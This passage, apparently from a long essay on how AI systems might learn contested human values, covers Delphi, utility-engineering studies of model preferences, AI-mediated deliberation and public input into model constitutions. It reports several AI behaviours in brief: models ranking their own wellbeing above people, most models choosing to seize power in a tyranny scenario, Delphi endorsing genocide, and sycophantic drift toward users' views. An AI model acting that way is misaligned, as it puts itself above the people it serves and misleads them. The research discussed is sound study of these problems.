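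"Correct" here means agreeing with the people who supplied the judgements, and a high score can hide disagreement among them. Suppose people are unanimous about 70 of 100 situations and split 60 to 40 on the other 30. A system that always gives the majority answer would score 100 per cent against the majority's labels, but it would agree with a randomly chosen person only 88 per cent of the time, and all its disagreements would be about the contested situations.

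People easily found mistakes in Delphi once it was open to the public. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children and objected only at $15 billion. Visitors soon got it to make racist and sexist statements and even to endorse genocide, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. These people were looking for failures, so their examples don't measure how often Delphi failed, but they do show that a high score on one collection of situations is weak evidence of how a model will handle questions of a different kind.

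Jiang and colleagues acknowledged biases and inconsistencies in Delphi. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, they said that it had trouble judging unlawful acts, and that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. Excusing it is a plain error, because hardly anyone defends the practice. But people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether it is wrong to steal money to feed hungry children, another of their examples. More training could correct the red-light error, but the theft case has no agreed answer to train towards.

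### Averages that read like verdicts

In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Zeerak Talat and colleagues object that Delphi turns averaged opinions into moral verdicts. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi's judgements descriptive, meaning that they predict what people would say. But "it's wrong" is a moral claim. A purely descriptive system could instead report, for example, that about 80 per cent of the people asked would call an act wrong, which would let readers see how many disagreed.

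The response also argues that the training judgements mix several kinds of claim. Delphi's judgement that drinking soy milk is bad for someone with a soy allergy is medical advice, while its judgement that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee reflects a rule of one church. A believer and an atheist could agree that the church has this rule and still disagree about whether anyone has a reason to follow it.

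Another objection is that Delphi can learn what people think in general only from a representative sample of the situations that call for moral judgement, and *A Word on Machine Ethics* doubts that anyone could say what such a sample would look like. Pollsters can compare their respondents with a census, but no equivalent exists for moral situations. The choice of situations therefore affects what the system learns, much as the choice of alternatives affects the result of a Borda count.

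Jiang and colleagues gave their method a philosophical basis that partly answers these complaints. In 1951, John Rawls proposed finding the patterns in the moral opinions of many people, and Delphi follows that proposal. But Rawls later added principles of justice, which can be used to correct common opinions and can themselves be revised in light of those opinions. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a first step and agree that it covers only the part that starts from opinions. It leaves out the principles that could be used to identify when a popular opinion is mistaken.

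The Delphi team took GPT-3's low score as evidence that developers have to teach morality explicitly. Barnett's argument about GPT-4, two years later, suggests that this conclusion was too strong, since a general model could answer such questions well without Delphi's collection of judgements. But OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on human feedback, so its answers don't show what a model can learn from text alone. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of the work, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) point out that millions of people already use chatbots to help them make decisions. Those people receive moral judgements from general models whether or not anyone built the models to give them.

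### Preferences that fit together

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that larger language models have organised preferences, not just the scraps of other people's opinions that Delphi's errors might suggest. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question with the options in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

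They then looked for scores that would explain the choices. Their model gives each outcome an average score μ and a spread σ, and predicts that the language model will choose X over Y with probability

P(X over Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its middle. If X's average is one point higher and each outcome has a σ² of 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 84 per cent. If each σ² is 2, the same gap gives only 69 per cent.

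The scores fitted larger models' answers better, and larger models contradicted themselves less. If a model chose at random, its choices would form a circle (A over B, B over C and C over A) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices did so in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the scores from the models' internal activity, which suggests that the scores are more than a summary of the answers.

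Consistency alone would be weak evidence of values. A model that always chose the outcome whose description came first alphabetically would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But it would fail two of the other tests, in which larger models valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results and valued some situations for what they were likely to lead to.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether these scores matched models' answers to open questions, which didn't limit them to two fixed options. One question asked which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that they tend to act on the scores, although the questions tested only what the models said they would do.

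A set of preferences can be coherent even if few people would endorse it. By the researchers' calculations, GPT-4o's preferences implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The ten-to-one ratio depends on a curve fitted to the scores, in which the utility of saving *N* lives is *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. If two countries' curves have the same slope *a* and differ in height by *d*, the exchange rate between lives is e^(*d*/*a*). Halving the slope while keeping the same gap between the curves would turn a rate of ten into a hundred. Modest differences in score can therefore produce extreme ratios when a model's scores rise only slightly with the number of lives.

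GPT-4o also discounted the future hyperbolically, as people do when they join a gym and then don't go. Many economists regard this pattern in people as a mistake. If a model copies it from human writing, the model has learned something true about people without separating their values from their errors. To remove the errors, a developer would again need a normative assumption about what counts as one.

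### Answers that change with the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives but allowed GPT-4o to answer that it had no preference. GPT-4o gave that answer for every pair of countries, so all 11 countries got the same score. When the researchers removed this option, an order of preference among the countries reappeared.

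This weakens the claim that GPT-4o has deep preferences between countries, but it doesn't fully explain the original result. A model with no leaning should split its forced choices evenly once the researchers have swapped the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues found a consistent leaning, and they had expected the model to deny it if asked directly. GPT-4o may have learned both that it should call all lives equal and a set of associations that tips its choice when it has to choose. Which of these matters depends on how people use the model, because a chatbot can decline to choose but a system that sends the last ambulance to one of two towns can't. Neither study tested a decision like that.

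Khan and colleagues also tested five leading models of the time on 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or had the models reply with a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who found that a model's answers resembled those of one country might therefore have found a different country by reversing the order of the options.

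In another experiment, the models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone, for example by stressing the individual or the group. Their preferences changed when Khan and colleagues asked them to give reasons before rating the letters. Some preferences also changed when the instructions addressed the models as career coaches instead of hiring managers.

People's answers depend on format too, as when the gamblers' prices contradicted their choices. Khan and colleagues compare the models' shifts with differences between countries, not with the shifts that the same changes would cause in human respondents. Their results show that these surveys are an unreliable way to measure a model's values, but it is less clear whether models are more changeable than people. Khan and colleagues also note that stable values may exist in narrower settings.

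The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Mazeika and colleagues found that the answers were consistent with one another when the form of the question stayed mostly the same, and Khan and colleagues found that the answers changed when the form did. Someone who wants to infer a goal from a language model's answers would therefore have to decide which way of asking reveals it, as with the gamblers' choices and prices.

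Both sets of experiments used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The trend that Mazeika and colleagues report suggests that later models would give more coherent answers. But those answers might not depend any less on format, since GPT-4o was among the more capable models in both studies.

### Whose opinions come out

If models learn from what people write, their opinions should lean towards those of the people who write most. Khan and colleagues cite earlier research that found that models lean towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They also cite Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, who found that models with typically liberal opinions gave notably conservative answers about religion, so a model's views on taxes may be a poor guide to its views on prayer.

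Mazeika and colleagues measured language models' preferences among 150 US policy proposals and compared them with simulated preferences for more than 30 politicians and party averages. Another language model produced the simulations, so the comparison places the models relative to that model's picture of American politics. Most of the models had similar preferences, which fits other reports of a left-leaning bias.

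A model that leans one way by default might still be able to represent other views when asked. Khan and colleagues tested this by telling models to answer as people from particular countries would. The average distance between a model's answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between people of different countries. After software tuned the instructions using half of the questions and people's answers, the ratio was still 1.94. Even then, people from another country were, on average, a better guide to a country's views than a model told to answer as its people would.

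*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a different weakness. It compared models' descriptions of national cultures with reference values on six dimensions, and the models placed all countries close together, near the middle of nearly every scale. Such answers can look accurate even when they miss the differences between countries. If two countries score 45 and 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, a model that answers 50 for both is off by only five points each time but misses the difference between them entirely. The study therefore also measures how far a model's description of each country departs from the global average.

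A model that reproduces a society's average opinion may do well on most questions and still leave out the disagreement that a government needs to know about when goals are contested.

### Giving a model an assembly's preferences

Mazeika and colleagues regard many of the preferences they found as undesirable, and they tried to replace them with those of a citizens' assembly, a body whose members are selected by lot to be representative of the public. They simulated the assembly by drawing profiles of citizens from United States census data and having a language model answer for each citizen. They then trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer each question in the same proportions as the simulated citizens.

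After this training, the model agreed with the simulated majority on 90.6 per cent of test questions, up from 73.2 per cent, so roughly two thirds of the disagreements had gone. Its political bias also fell visibly. The share of open questions on which it named its highest-scoring option fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent, which suggests that the link between its scores and its free choices mostly remained.

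The experiment is good evidence that developers can move a model's preferences towards a target and that the change carries over to new questions. It is weak evidence about what a real assembly would want, because the model may have learned how another model portrays Americans rather than what Americans prefer. If language models understate the differences between groups, a simulated assembly will probably contain less disagreement than a real one.

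The researchers also chose the assembly as the target. They defend it as a balanced way to reach decisions on divisive questions, which is a reasonable argument from democratic theory. But neither the first model's preferences nor the census gave a reason to choose it, and the same method would have worked with a simulated party conference. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their work raises profound questions about whose values developers should instil.

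### Why developers' models disagree

Language models from different companies have surprisingly similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike as the models became more capable. They suggest that the main cause is overlapping training text. If so, the models aren't independent sources, and agreement among twenty of them adds little to the evidence from one.

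Some clear differences remain. CivAI, an American nonprofit, built a website that puts ethical and political questions to 20 leading models. For The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions*, a journalist asked them ten times to pick a favourite person from Mahatma Gandhi and the technology executives Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. Nearly every model picked Gandhi. Two newer models from Musk's company xAI, Grok-4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1, picked Musk every time, although the older Grok-3 picked Gandhi.

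Another question described a corrupt government that had rigged elections and made dissidents disappear. Decades of peaceful protest had failed. Most models chose to overthrow the government and seize power themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to do nothing, but explained that it was objecting to the options, not recommending inaction. Anyone who counted only the answers would have missed this. The majority's answer isn't obviously right either, since many people who hate tyranny would distrust anyone who offered to end it by taking power.

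Such differences could arise because text alone doesn't settle contested questions. To predict the next word well, a model has to continue a speech for or against the death penalty with arguments for the same side, so early training rewards it for being able to argue both. Later training usually determines which side the finished chatbot takes when a user asks for its own opinion, through the examples developers write, the evaluators they hire and the rule for pooling those evaluators' comparisons.

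A language model can end up with an opinion that nobody chose for it. Two companies might hire evaluators in different countries to judge politeness, and end up with models that differ on the death penalty. Models can differ like this because their training text doesn't fully determine which opinions they express. A developer's deliberate choice is one of several other things that can influence the result.

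Something xAI changed between versions probably reversed Grok's answer, since the world's writing about Gandhi and Musk is unlikely to have changed enough in the meantime to do so. Having its own company's chief executive on the list doesn't alone explain Grok's choice, because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were there too and their companies' models preferred Gandhi. Grok 4.1 Fast's explanation for choosing Musk was that he had founded the company that built it. That could be the cause, but a model's explanation of its answer isn't reliable evidence of how it produced that answer. It is also unclear whether anyone at xAI intended the result, since the company might only have trained the model to identify strongly with its maker.

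A controlled experiment would separate the effects of text and later training better than a comparison of finished products. Researchers could copy a model trained only on text and give each copy different later training. Answers shared by every copy would probably come from the text, while differences would come from the later training. Mazeika and colleagues' retraining of Llama is one arm of such an experiment, and it shows that a fairly simple procedure can change many answers. If the copies all condemned cruelty but disagreed about the death penalty, the text would have determined their answers to moral questions that few people dispute, and the developers' choices would have determined their answers to contested ones.

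### Values that developers write down

Developers have begun to make some of these choices openly, in documents that describe in ordinary language how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its a constitution. Developers can also use such documents in training. In a method that Anthropic described in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and those judgements replace some of the human comparisons in later training.

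Value learning was supposed to spare people from writing the goal down by hand, but they are now writing it down again. A document of this kind can be much shorter than the list of weights that a Soviet planner needed, because the model already has a good idea of what words such as "honest" and "cruel" mean. This is the practical side of Barnett's argument. Likewise, a genie that had read as much as GPT-4 wouldn't need to be told that the mother should leave the building alive.

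The method works less well with words whose use people dispute. Suppose developers write a document instructing a model to be fair, and a city asks the model to decide who can borrow its thousand laptops. The model's training data includes defences of lending by need, by merit and by lottery. If the document doesn't specify which is fair, the rest of the model's training will determine which one it uses, and the developers may not find out which until the laptops have been lent. If the document specifies lending by need, the developers have taken a side in the dispute.

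They could instead tell the model to explain each view without recommending one. This is often sensible in conversation, and it resembles the neutral option that GPT-4o chose when Khan and colleagues offered it. But a model that has to hand out the laptops can't stay neutral, because every list of recipients follows some rule and keeping the laptops back helps nobody.

A published document describing how a model should behave makes it easier to find out why models differ. If two companies' documents give opposite instructions on a question and their models answer accordingly, the difference is probably deliberate. If the instructions agree but the answers differ, the training is more likely to be the cause. CivAI points out that society has no consensus about what AI models should believe, so no document could simply record one. Some developers have asked members of the public to help with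 the drafting, but those people still have to choose what the document should say.

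## Deliberation and public input

The methods described so far learn from what people have already done, chosen or written. A government could instead let people discuss a question, give them time to change their minds, and then record what they accept. This would suit Helen, who had no ranking of the school closures to discover. She might form one after hearing from a teacher and from the neighbour with weak lungs, and the government would then record something she had agreed to.

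Deliberation is slow and hard to scale. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem using the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, which is that a democracy can't easily have everyone take part, count equally and think carefully all at once. A national vote includes everyone and counts them equally, while a citizens' assembly combines equality with careful thought, but only for a few hundred people. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to ease the trilemma by training language models to mediate.

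### Writing a statement that a group will accept

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) recruited 3,211 people in Britain and divided them into 746 small groups. Each group saw a political question, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads, and each member privately wrote a short opinion. A language model used the opinions to generate 16 candidate statements on the group's behalf. A reward model used each member's opinion to predict how strongly that member would agree with each candidate. A welfare function combined these predictions to select one statement, which the members rated on a seven-point scale.

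Unlike pooled reward models, this model makes a separate prediction for each person, so the researchers had to choose explicitly how to combine the predictions. They used a family of welfare functions that ranges from the average, through the Nash product, to the welfare of the worst-off member. In a separate experiment, the choice of function made no reliable difference to the ratings. Picking statements by average agreement had already raised the agreement of the strongest dissenter, probably because a writer can usually add a clause that pleases a dissenter without losing anyone else's support. The choice of function would probably matter more for a decision with only two options, such as whether to close a school.

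More than 70 per cent of the time, the members preferred the chosen statements to those of models that had only received instructions. They preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion from another member 65 per cent of the time. About half of the questions divided the group at the start, and in 40.8 per cent of those cases everyone at least weakly agreed with the same statement.

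To test whether good prose alone explained these results, Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out of the model's input. Those members agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the others did on the seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same. The statements therefore reflected the particular opinions the model was given.

### The Habermas Machine

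Two years later, many of the same researchers added a chance for participants to object. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five.

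The machine begins as before, with private opinions, candidate statements and predictions for each member. But it turns the predictions into rankings and uses them to hold a simulated election among the statements. The members then rank the leading statements themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner. The machine uses the criticisms to write revised statements and runs another simulated election. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the top one and the earlier winner. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

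In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues explain why they moved from welfare functions to rankings. A welfare function assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be weighed against another's, and it may reward people who exaggerate theirs. With rankings, however, the machine doesn't account for how much each member has at stake. Under the voting method, unlike Borda count, adding near-copies of a statement can't change which of the other statements would win.

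To compare the machine with people, the researchers picked one participant in each of 75 groups to act as mediator, gave them some training, and offered a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words to the mediators' 105, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the group fairly or included the minority's view. The mediators weren't professionals and couldn't revise their statements after hearing objections, so the result is little evidence of how the machine would compare with an experienced mediator who had more time.

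Taking objections into account seems to help. Members preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. They might have liked any statement that came after more effort, so the researchers ran a version in which members wrote criticisms but the machine was not always shown them. Groups still ranked the statements that took account of the criticisms higher than those that did not.

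The researchers also asked people where they stood on each issue before and after. They measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points, roughly what would happen if one person switched sides in one of every five groups, turning a three-to-two split into four to one. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. Opinions seemed to converge similarly in rounds that a human mediator won, so having a mediator may matter more than whether the mediator is a machine.

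Minorities influenced the wording of the statements more than people's final positions. They made up 29 per cent of the average divided group, and by the researchers' measure their opinions carried 29 per cent of the weight in the first statement and 36 per cent in the revised one. Yet the initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

Two hundred people chosen to be representative of the United Kingdom met online in small groups for three one-hour sessions in 2023. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion shifted in a consistent direction across the groups.

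| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is weaker for the last three rows, and opinion on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts, but people may have been persuaded by good reasons or may have worked out which views the others found respectable. The sessions also didn't include the expert evidence that a citizens' assembly normally hears, so a group that began with a false belief about prisons could have ended with one.

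### Endorsing a statement and sharing a goal

Suppose the hundred citizens who disagree about closing schools all endorse this statement: "The city should protect its most vulnerable residents and keep disruption to children's education to a minimum." Both the sixty who want the schools open and the forty who want them shut can accept it. They have agreed that both aims matter, but their disagreement was about how much of one to give up for the other. Agreement on a statement is agreement on a contested goal only if the statement rules out something that some of its supporters wanted.

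Bakker and colleagues print an example, picked at random from their divisive questions, that falls short of this. Of three people asked about speed limits, one wanted them lowered to cut pollution and deaths, one wanted some of the lower limits reduced further in built-up areas, and one thought them mostly fine. The model wrote that the current limits were appropriate and that there should be stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fast driving. All three might accept that statement, but it leaves out any reduction in limits, which two of them had asked for.

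A system that searches for the most widely endorsed wording may favour vague statements, because vague wording loses fewer supporters than precise wording when the details divide people. Vagueness doesn't fully explain the Habermas Machine's results, since participants' positions on the issues also moved closer together. Still, in 60.3 per cent of cases participants said their view hadn't changed, and in 66.6 per cent they said the group's statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so in at least a quarter of cases participants reported no change of mind but preferred the group's wording to their own. Some may have found that the statement expressed their view better, while others may have found it broad enough to include their view.

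Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement needn't express a single view. It can set out where people differ, and members may endorse it because they think the process was fair. This is a reasonable defence of using the machine as a mediator, but such a statement is of little use as an objective, because an accurate description of a disagreement doesn't specify what to optimise.

In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) reports Volpe's argument that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, whose theory doesn't treat consensus as the goal of deliberation. Other critics he cites object that the choice of what to optimise already contains a view of what deliberation is for. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the machine's procedure "a very controlled form of deliberation", in which participants never deal with one another directly. Communications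 of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who meet in person may gain something that private messages to a mediator can't provide.

Zaghouani's remedy is to let participants see which contributions each clause of a statement is based on and challenge any clause that misrepresents them. Every statement would have to name the conflicts it leaves unresolved, and people would have the final say, including a right of veto. The system would choose among candidate statements by a weighted sum of predicted endorsement, coverage of the main positions and representation of minorities, minus a penalty for leaving out important criticisms. Nobody has yet tested this design, and it raises the Soviet planner's difficulty again, since somebody has to decide how much endorsement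 to give up for more coverage. Zaghouani wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on limits for the weights before deliberation starts.

*Habermolt* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and delegates deliberation to AI representatives. It argues that human attention now limits participation, because machines can already combine thousands of opinions while people still have to read, write and come back. Delegating might let far more people take part in some sense. But the point of deliberation was that people might change their minds, and a conversation that Helen's representative had without her can't change hers. Unless she reads what it agreed to and accepts it, the result is once again a prediction of her preferences.

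### Recording reasons as well as conclusions

A group statement records what people accept but little of why they accept it. In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit, published moral graph elicitation, a method that starts from the reasons. A chatbot first asks each participant what she would pay attention to in making a good choice in a difficult situation. If Helen says she wants the schools open, the chatbot asks what she has in mind, and she may say that she looks out for children who are falling behind without anyone noticing. That is recorded on a card as her value. "Keep the schools open" wouldn't qualify as a value, because people could hold that position for many reasons.

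Participants then see pairs of cards, each with a short story about someone who used to act on the first card's value and now acts on the second's. They say whether that person has become wiser. When enough say yes, the method draws an arrow from the first card to the second. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph, and participants collectively regard the values that many arrows lead to as wiser in that situation.

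Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of about 500 Americans on three deliberately divisive questions, including how a chatbot should advise someone considering an abortion. About 89 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't come out on top. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked near the top even though nobody had labelled those people experts.

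The graph has two advantages over a ranking of policies. It shows which considerations lie behind a conclusion, so a city could apply them to a situation nobody discussed. It can also leave two values unconnected, which records a conflict that a single score would hide. But each arrow rests on the participants' judgement that some change made a person wiser. In a strict religious town, they might say that a woman grew wiser when she learned to defer to her husband. The graph would correctly record this as the town's opinion, but using it as guidance requires assuming that people recognise wisdom when they see it. That assumption is much more reasonable for some towns and topics than for others.

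The chatbot could also affect the values it records. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) ran a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. They found that both models tended to shift towards a user's view on contested questions and seldom revised their answers for good reasons. A chatbot that agrees with everyone may put participants at ease, but it won't press them on whether they mean what they said.

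In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from chatbots to markets, companies and governments. A person's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score on a social media platform, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for its investors, and less of the original value remains at each step. They blame this partly on how institutions represent values. A preference ranking is the same whether someone puts her career first out of ambition or because her family pressures her to. Written principles can convey more, but slogans can replace them, and the text doesn't settle how to apply them to a new case.

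As an alternative, they propose "thick models of value", which record how a value relates to a person's reasons, her other values and the norms she shares with others. Suppose one group wants to protect free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another wants to limit harmful speech because it threatens people's dignity. A thick model would record these reasons, which the groups could then argue about, whereas a preference model records only their opposite rankings.

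Edelman and colleagues compare their models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what people say. The models are somewhat less neutral than this suggests, because they are supposed to separate lasting values from addictions, fads and the effects of manipulation, and people disagree about where those lines fall. For example, some would see a teenager's religious conversion as growth, while others would see it as manipulation. Edelman and colleagues criticise behavioural economists for using outside standards to correct preferences, but their own models also need such standards, though they are more open about using them. By their own account, the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

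### Public input into a model's rules

AI companies have used simpler methods to ask the public about the documents that govern their models. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's suggestions through Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote. The organisers turned the most widely supported statements into a "public constitution", trained a small model on it, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI.

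Polis found two groups of voters, and the organisers favoured statements that both groups supported. Polis scores each statement by roughly multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 90 per cent agreement in one group and 30 per cent in the other scores 0.27, while one with 60 per cent in each group scores 0.36, although the average is 60 per cent in both cases. This is the Nash rule from welfare economics, applied to groups of voters, and the organisers made it part of the procedure by adopting the score.

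The public's text and Anthropic's overlapped by about half. The public's put more weight on balanced, objective answers and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it tended to describe good behaviour where Anthropic's described behaviour to avoid. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias. Anthropic did not replace its own text with the public's, but it later added a principle from this work about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

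For a contested goal, the public constitution's omissions matter as much as its contents. The two groups divided over whether the AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and over whether it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so the text included neither principle. A model trained on the rest would still have to take some position when a user asked whether the city should close its schools. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that developers often discard training examples on which evaluators disagree, which teaches models to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist.

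OpenAI published its own exercise, called "collective alignment", in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their rankings. It then had a model rank the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and looked at where the rankings differed. Participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI changed its wording in response to some of the disagreements and rejected other changes. For example, participants were fairly comfortable with chatbots writing political material tailored to particular people, but OpenAI kept its restriction because of the risk of mass manipulation.

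That refusal may well have been wise, and it shows that the company was in charge. The company picked the questions, the participants and the changes, so the exercise was a consultation. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists a growing number of other consultations, including a civic assembly in Snohomish, Washington, and panels in Utah. Rose, who previously worked on policy at Meta, wants the public to define values and priorities, and experts to put them into practice. This division is sensible for much of the work, but the laptop case shows how hard it is to maintain with a word like "fair".

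*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes to give the public some actual power through a People's AI Constitution Council. Its members, 100 randomly selected Americans, would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would test how models behave under each constitution but would have no vote.

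Choosing three constitutions avoids forcing a single answer on a divided country, but it lets the companies decide which of the three to use. A council that picks from finished drafts also depends on people who can write good ones, and the companies have the most practice. Frazier presents the plan as a sketch to start a discussion.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

Anthropic, OpenAI and Frazier all assume that asking the public makes a model's rules more acceptable, even if it doesn't make them more correct. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, gives the fullest argument for this in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He holds that the task is to find fair principles for AI rather than to look for the true moral theory.

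If researchers did find the true theory, and it implied that the schools should close, they would still have to convince everyone else. John Rawls held that people who reason carefully and in good faith will go on disagreeing about how to live, which he called the fact of reasonable pluralism. If he was right, evidence and argument wouldn't be enough to persuade everyone. Researchers who built the theory into a powerful system anyway would be imposing their values on people who had reasonable grounds to reject them. Gabriel regards that as a form of domination, even if the theory is true.

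He therefore asks whether people who disagree about morality could still agree on a fair way to choose principles for AI. They could keep their own beliefs, since they would need to agree only on the principles for AI and could do so for different reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. For example, a Christian might support a ban on torture because life is sacred, and a utilitarian might support it because torture causes suffering.

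Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles. One is to look for principles that people around the world already accept, such as human rights, his main candidate. Rights against violence have wide support but leave most decisions open, while rights to goods such as health care and education would guide more decisions but have less support. Neither kind settles the school closures, where a right to education conflicts with a right to protection from disease.

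Another way is Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and suggests more tentatively that they might also want people to be able to control it and want it to benefit the worst-off. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue for maximising average welfare, so the veil doesn't settle the dispute between utilitarians and those who would prioritise the worst-off. The choice is also hypothetical, since nobody has ever been in that position.

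The remaining way is to combine people's actual views, either by adding up their preferences or by having them discuss and vote. Gabriel sees serious obstacles to adding up preferences, including Arrow's theorem, and is more hopeful about discussion and voting. A vote can give principles a legitimacy that a philosophical argument can't, because people have endorsed them. He thinks this may be necessary for powerful systems that make decisions for a whole country.

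If Gabriel is right, a government could have good reason to follow the outcome of a fair vote on school closures, and those who lost could have good reason to accept it, even if no one had shown that the outcome was best. This seems to describe how democracies live with disagreement better than a search for the correct welfare function does. Gabriel's argument also implies that a system that had learned the correct answer would not have the right to act on it for that reason alone.

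### Disputes about the procedure

People who disagree about what to do may also disagree about how to decide. If sixty citizens want to open the schools and doing so would endanger forty others, the sixty will like a majority vote, but the forty may want a rule that protects them from being outvoted. Gabriel accepts that a vote on how to vote raises the same problem. He follows Sen in thinking that no perfect procedure exists and that designing a workable one is closer to a craft.

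The regress is less damaging if people disagree less about procedures than about outcomes, which often seems to be true. Losing parties usually accept election results, and most of the participants who made the moral graph thought it fair even when their own value hadn't won. But they had little to lose, since the result wouldn't decide anything like whether their children's schools closed. Gabriel's argument also assumes that people are free and equal, a moral premise that no record of deliberation could supply. Someone who believes that priests should rule will reject it. Rawls asks for agreement only among reasonable people, so a great deal depends on who counts as reasonable. People who accept that everyone is free and equal, as most people in democracies probably do, have a good reason to prefer public input to a company's private judgement.

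The choice of participants matters too. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that it makes no sense to call a system aligned without saying for whom. The paper distinguishes the companies and users on whose behalf a system acts from everyone else it affects. Only Americans voted on Anthropic's public constitution, although people in many countries use the company's models. Children and people not yet born can't sit on Frazier's council.

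Choosing people by lot removes some of the bias but can miss small groups by chance. If a condition affects 2 per cent of the population, a simple lottery for 100 seats would pick no one from that group about 13 per cent of the time. Organisers can reserve places for particular groups, but they have to decide which groups count. They also can't reserve places for people who refuse to come, and those who most distrust such exercises are probably the most likely to refuse.

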